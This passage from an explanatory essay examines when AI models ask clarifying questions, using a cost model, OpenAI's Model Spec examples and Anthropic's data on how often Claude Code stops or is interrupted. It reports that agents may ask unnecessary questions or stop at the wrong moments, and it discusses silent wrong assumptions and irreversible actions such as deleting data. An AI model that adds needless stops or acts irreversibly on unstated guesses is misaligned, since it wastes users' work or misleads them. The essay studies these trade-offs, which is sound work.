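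Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether asking would have saved the builders work. The builders' habits therefore show what people choose to do when mistakes are easy to see and fix, and may not be a good guide to other situations.

### Assumptions that users never see

The answer-first view relies on users correcting wrong guesses, but they can't correct an assumption they never see. The cost example can show how much this matters. Let *m* be the share of wrong silent guesses that the user notices and repairs at a cost of 3. The average cost of guessing silently is then

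$$0.3\,\bigl[\,3m + 10(1-m)\,\bigr]$$

If users notice every mistake, a silent guess has a loss of 0.9, the same as stating the assumption, and the answer-first view is right. The loss rises to 3 if they notice none. A silent guess has a lower loss than a question only if users notice at least 48% of the mistakes.

In Minecraft, *m* is close to 1. It is also high when someone asks for a birthday poem and gets a solemn one. It is much lower for "Who played Annie?", because a user who meant the 2014 film and reads "Aileen Quinn" may have no reason to doubt the answer. It is lowest when the user doesn't know a second reading exists. For example, a reader in Scotland who doesn't know that prescription charges differ between the UK's nations has no way to notice that an answer describes England.

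Some evidence suggests that users catch mistakes. The researchers who took part in Wen and colleagues' study often reworded a query after reading the answer, usually adding information missing from the first version. But they were experts reading reports in their own field, and the study couldn't count the gaps they missed. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on plainly worded answers nearly 90% of the time. The game tested confidence rather than ambiguity, but when a model guesses what a question means without saying so, its answer is worded just as plainly.

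The same formula applies to a stated assumption if *m* is the share of users who read and understand it. Stating an assumption in the last line of a long report may be barely better than not stating it. An assumption in the first few words of an answer, as in "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn", is quick to read and hard to miss.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the section on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions gives advice close to Horvitz's rule. A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and say what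 further information would help. Where possible, it should ask while doing preliminary work, so that the question causes less delay.

OpenAI illustrates the advice with sample replies.

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List colleges in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester | Ask which Rochester |
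| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, or answer comprehensively | List the San Francisco Giants without any sign that the user means them |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Write a generic card |
| Translate Python into JavaScript and output only code | Write the code, with a comment naming the assumed environment | Ask where the code will run |
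| What is the pill in this blurry photo for? | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess that it is ibuprofen |

Most of these choices make sense given the problems the alternatives could cause. A wrong guess about a pill could harm someone. A developer who wants only code may feed the reply straight into another program, where a question would cause an error, so a comment in the code is the best available flag. Asking before drafting the card is harder to justify, since a user could read a generic draft and ask for changes, but OpenAI thinks such a draft "would not really advance the conversation".

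The Rochester and Giants examples are harder to tell apart. The rejected Giants reply names the San Francisco team, so a fan of the New York Giants would notice the mistake at once. OpenAI doesn't explain why a guess is right for the city and wrong for the team. One possible reason is that "Rochester" is much more likely to mean the city in New York than any other, whereas "Giants" has no similarly dominant meaning. If the three teams were equally likely, a guess would be wrong two thirds of the time, which is the error rate at which asking and stating an assumption were equally burdensome in the earlier example. OpenAI accepts answering with the San Francisco roster if the model's memory of past conversations shows that the user supports that team.

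In a separate section, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty, including uncertainty about what the user wants, when it would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging makes a reply slightly worse when the model's guess is right and better when it is wrong. The ranking doesn't include clarifying questions.

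Both sections are "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec, and context alone can override them. By contrast, neither users nor developers could override OpenAI's rules on side effects in the 2025 version. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In another, the user asks the model to book a trip to London. The approved reply lists the dates, the budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then waits for approval.

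OpenAI also warns against too many confirmations, because users may get used to approving everything without reading it. The earlier calculations leave out this effect because they treat each flag separately. A flag about something trivial can make users less likely to read the next one, which lowers *m* for every later flag, including those that matter most.

### What changed in October 2026

The revised Model Spec puts OpenAI's advice under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. A model that used context better would need to ask fewer questions, as in the example of the Giants fan. But a model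 that relies on an old memory may make an assumption the user has no reason to expect.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a response to models that take more consequential actions and therefore need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. An incomplete request is one such situation.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The revised version still tells models to seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, and to cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous question if they can. A model could cover them by listing the possible readings in its reply.

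In one change that affects irreversible actions, OpenAI moved its rules on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a user can explicitly override them. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. There is an argument for letting users decide, because someone working on a disposable copy of a database loses little if the agent deletes the wrong table, and may reasonably tell it to stop asking.

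### How often Claude Code asks

OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow the spec, so published guidance is weak evidence of what models do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, using 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software.

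Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted on 7.1%.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for its stops and for users' interruptions. The table shows the five most common of each.

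| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other details needed to diagnose a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
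| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about vague or incomplete requests. Some of the choices between approaches probably concerned ambiguity too, because a request that leaves the approach open may allow several results. Others may have been ordinary design decisions that the user wanted to make. Stops for a missing password don't involve ambiguity, but they still count as times Claude consults the user.

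Anthropic suggests that Claude asks for clarification more often on complex tasks partly because it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. A model that asked at random points could produce the same pattern, because complex tasks tend to have more steps per turn and so more chances to stop. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often Claude asks per step and whether users' answers changed what it did next.

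The comparison with interruptions doesn't show that Claude asks often enough either. Users can interrupt over a problem only if they notice it while Claude is working, so the comparison leaves out unnoticed assumptions. Many users aren't checking each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. These experienced users did interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were still paying attention.

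Almost a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct something, which gives some idea of what Claude misses. In some of these cases, Claude had presumably continued without information it could have asked for. In others it may have made an ordinary mistake, and the category doesn't separate the two.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Its *trustworthy agents* describes getting agents to pursue the goals users would want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them, and says this depends on an agent knowing when to stop and ask. OpenAI's March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec puts more weight on continuing, and expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. The companies differ in emphasis,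 but both want their agents to work independently and to ask when necessary.

The case for asking first is strongest for irreversible actions, which appear to be rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent could therefore ask before every irreversible action and still interrupt its user only occasionally. But this figure also comes from Claude classifying single actions without seeing the whole task. A series of reversible steps can waste hours of work if they all depend on one wrong assumption, so an agent also has reason to state its assumptions before starting a long task.
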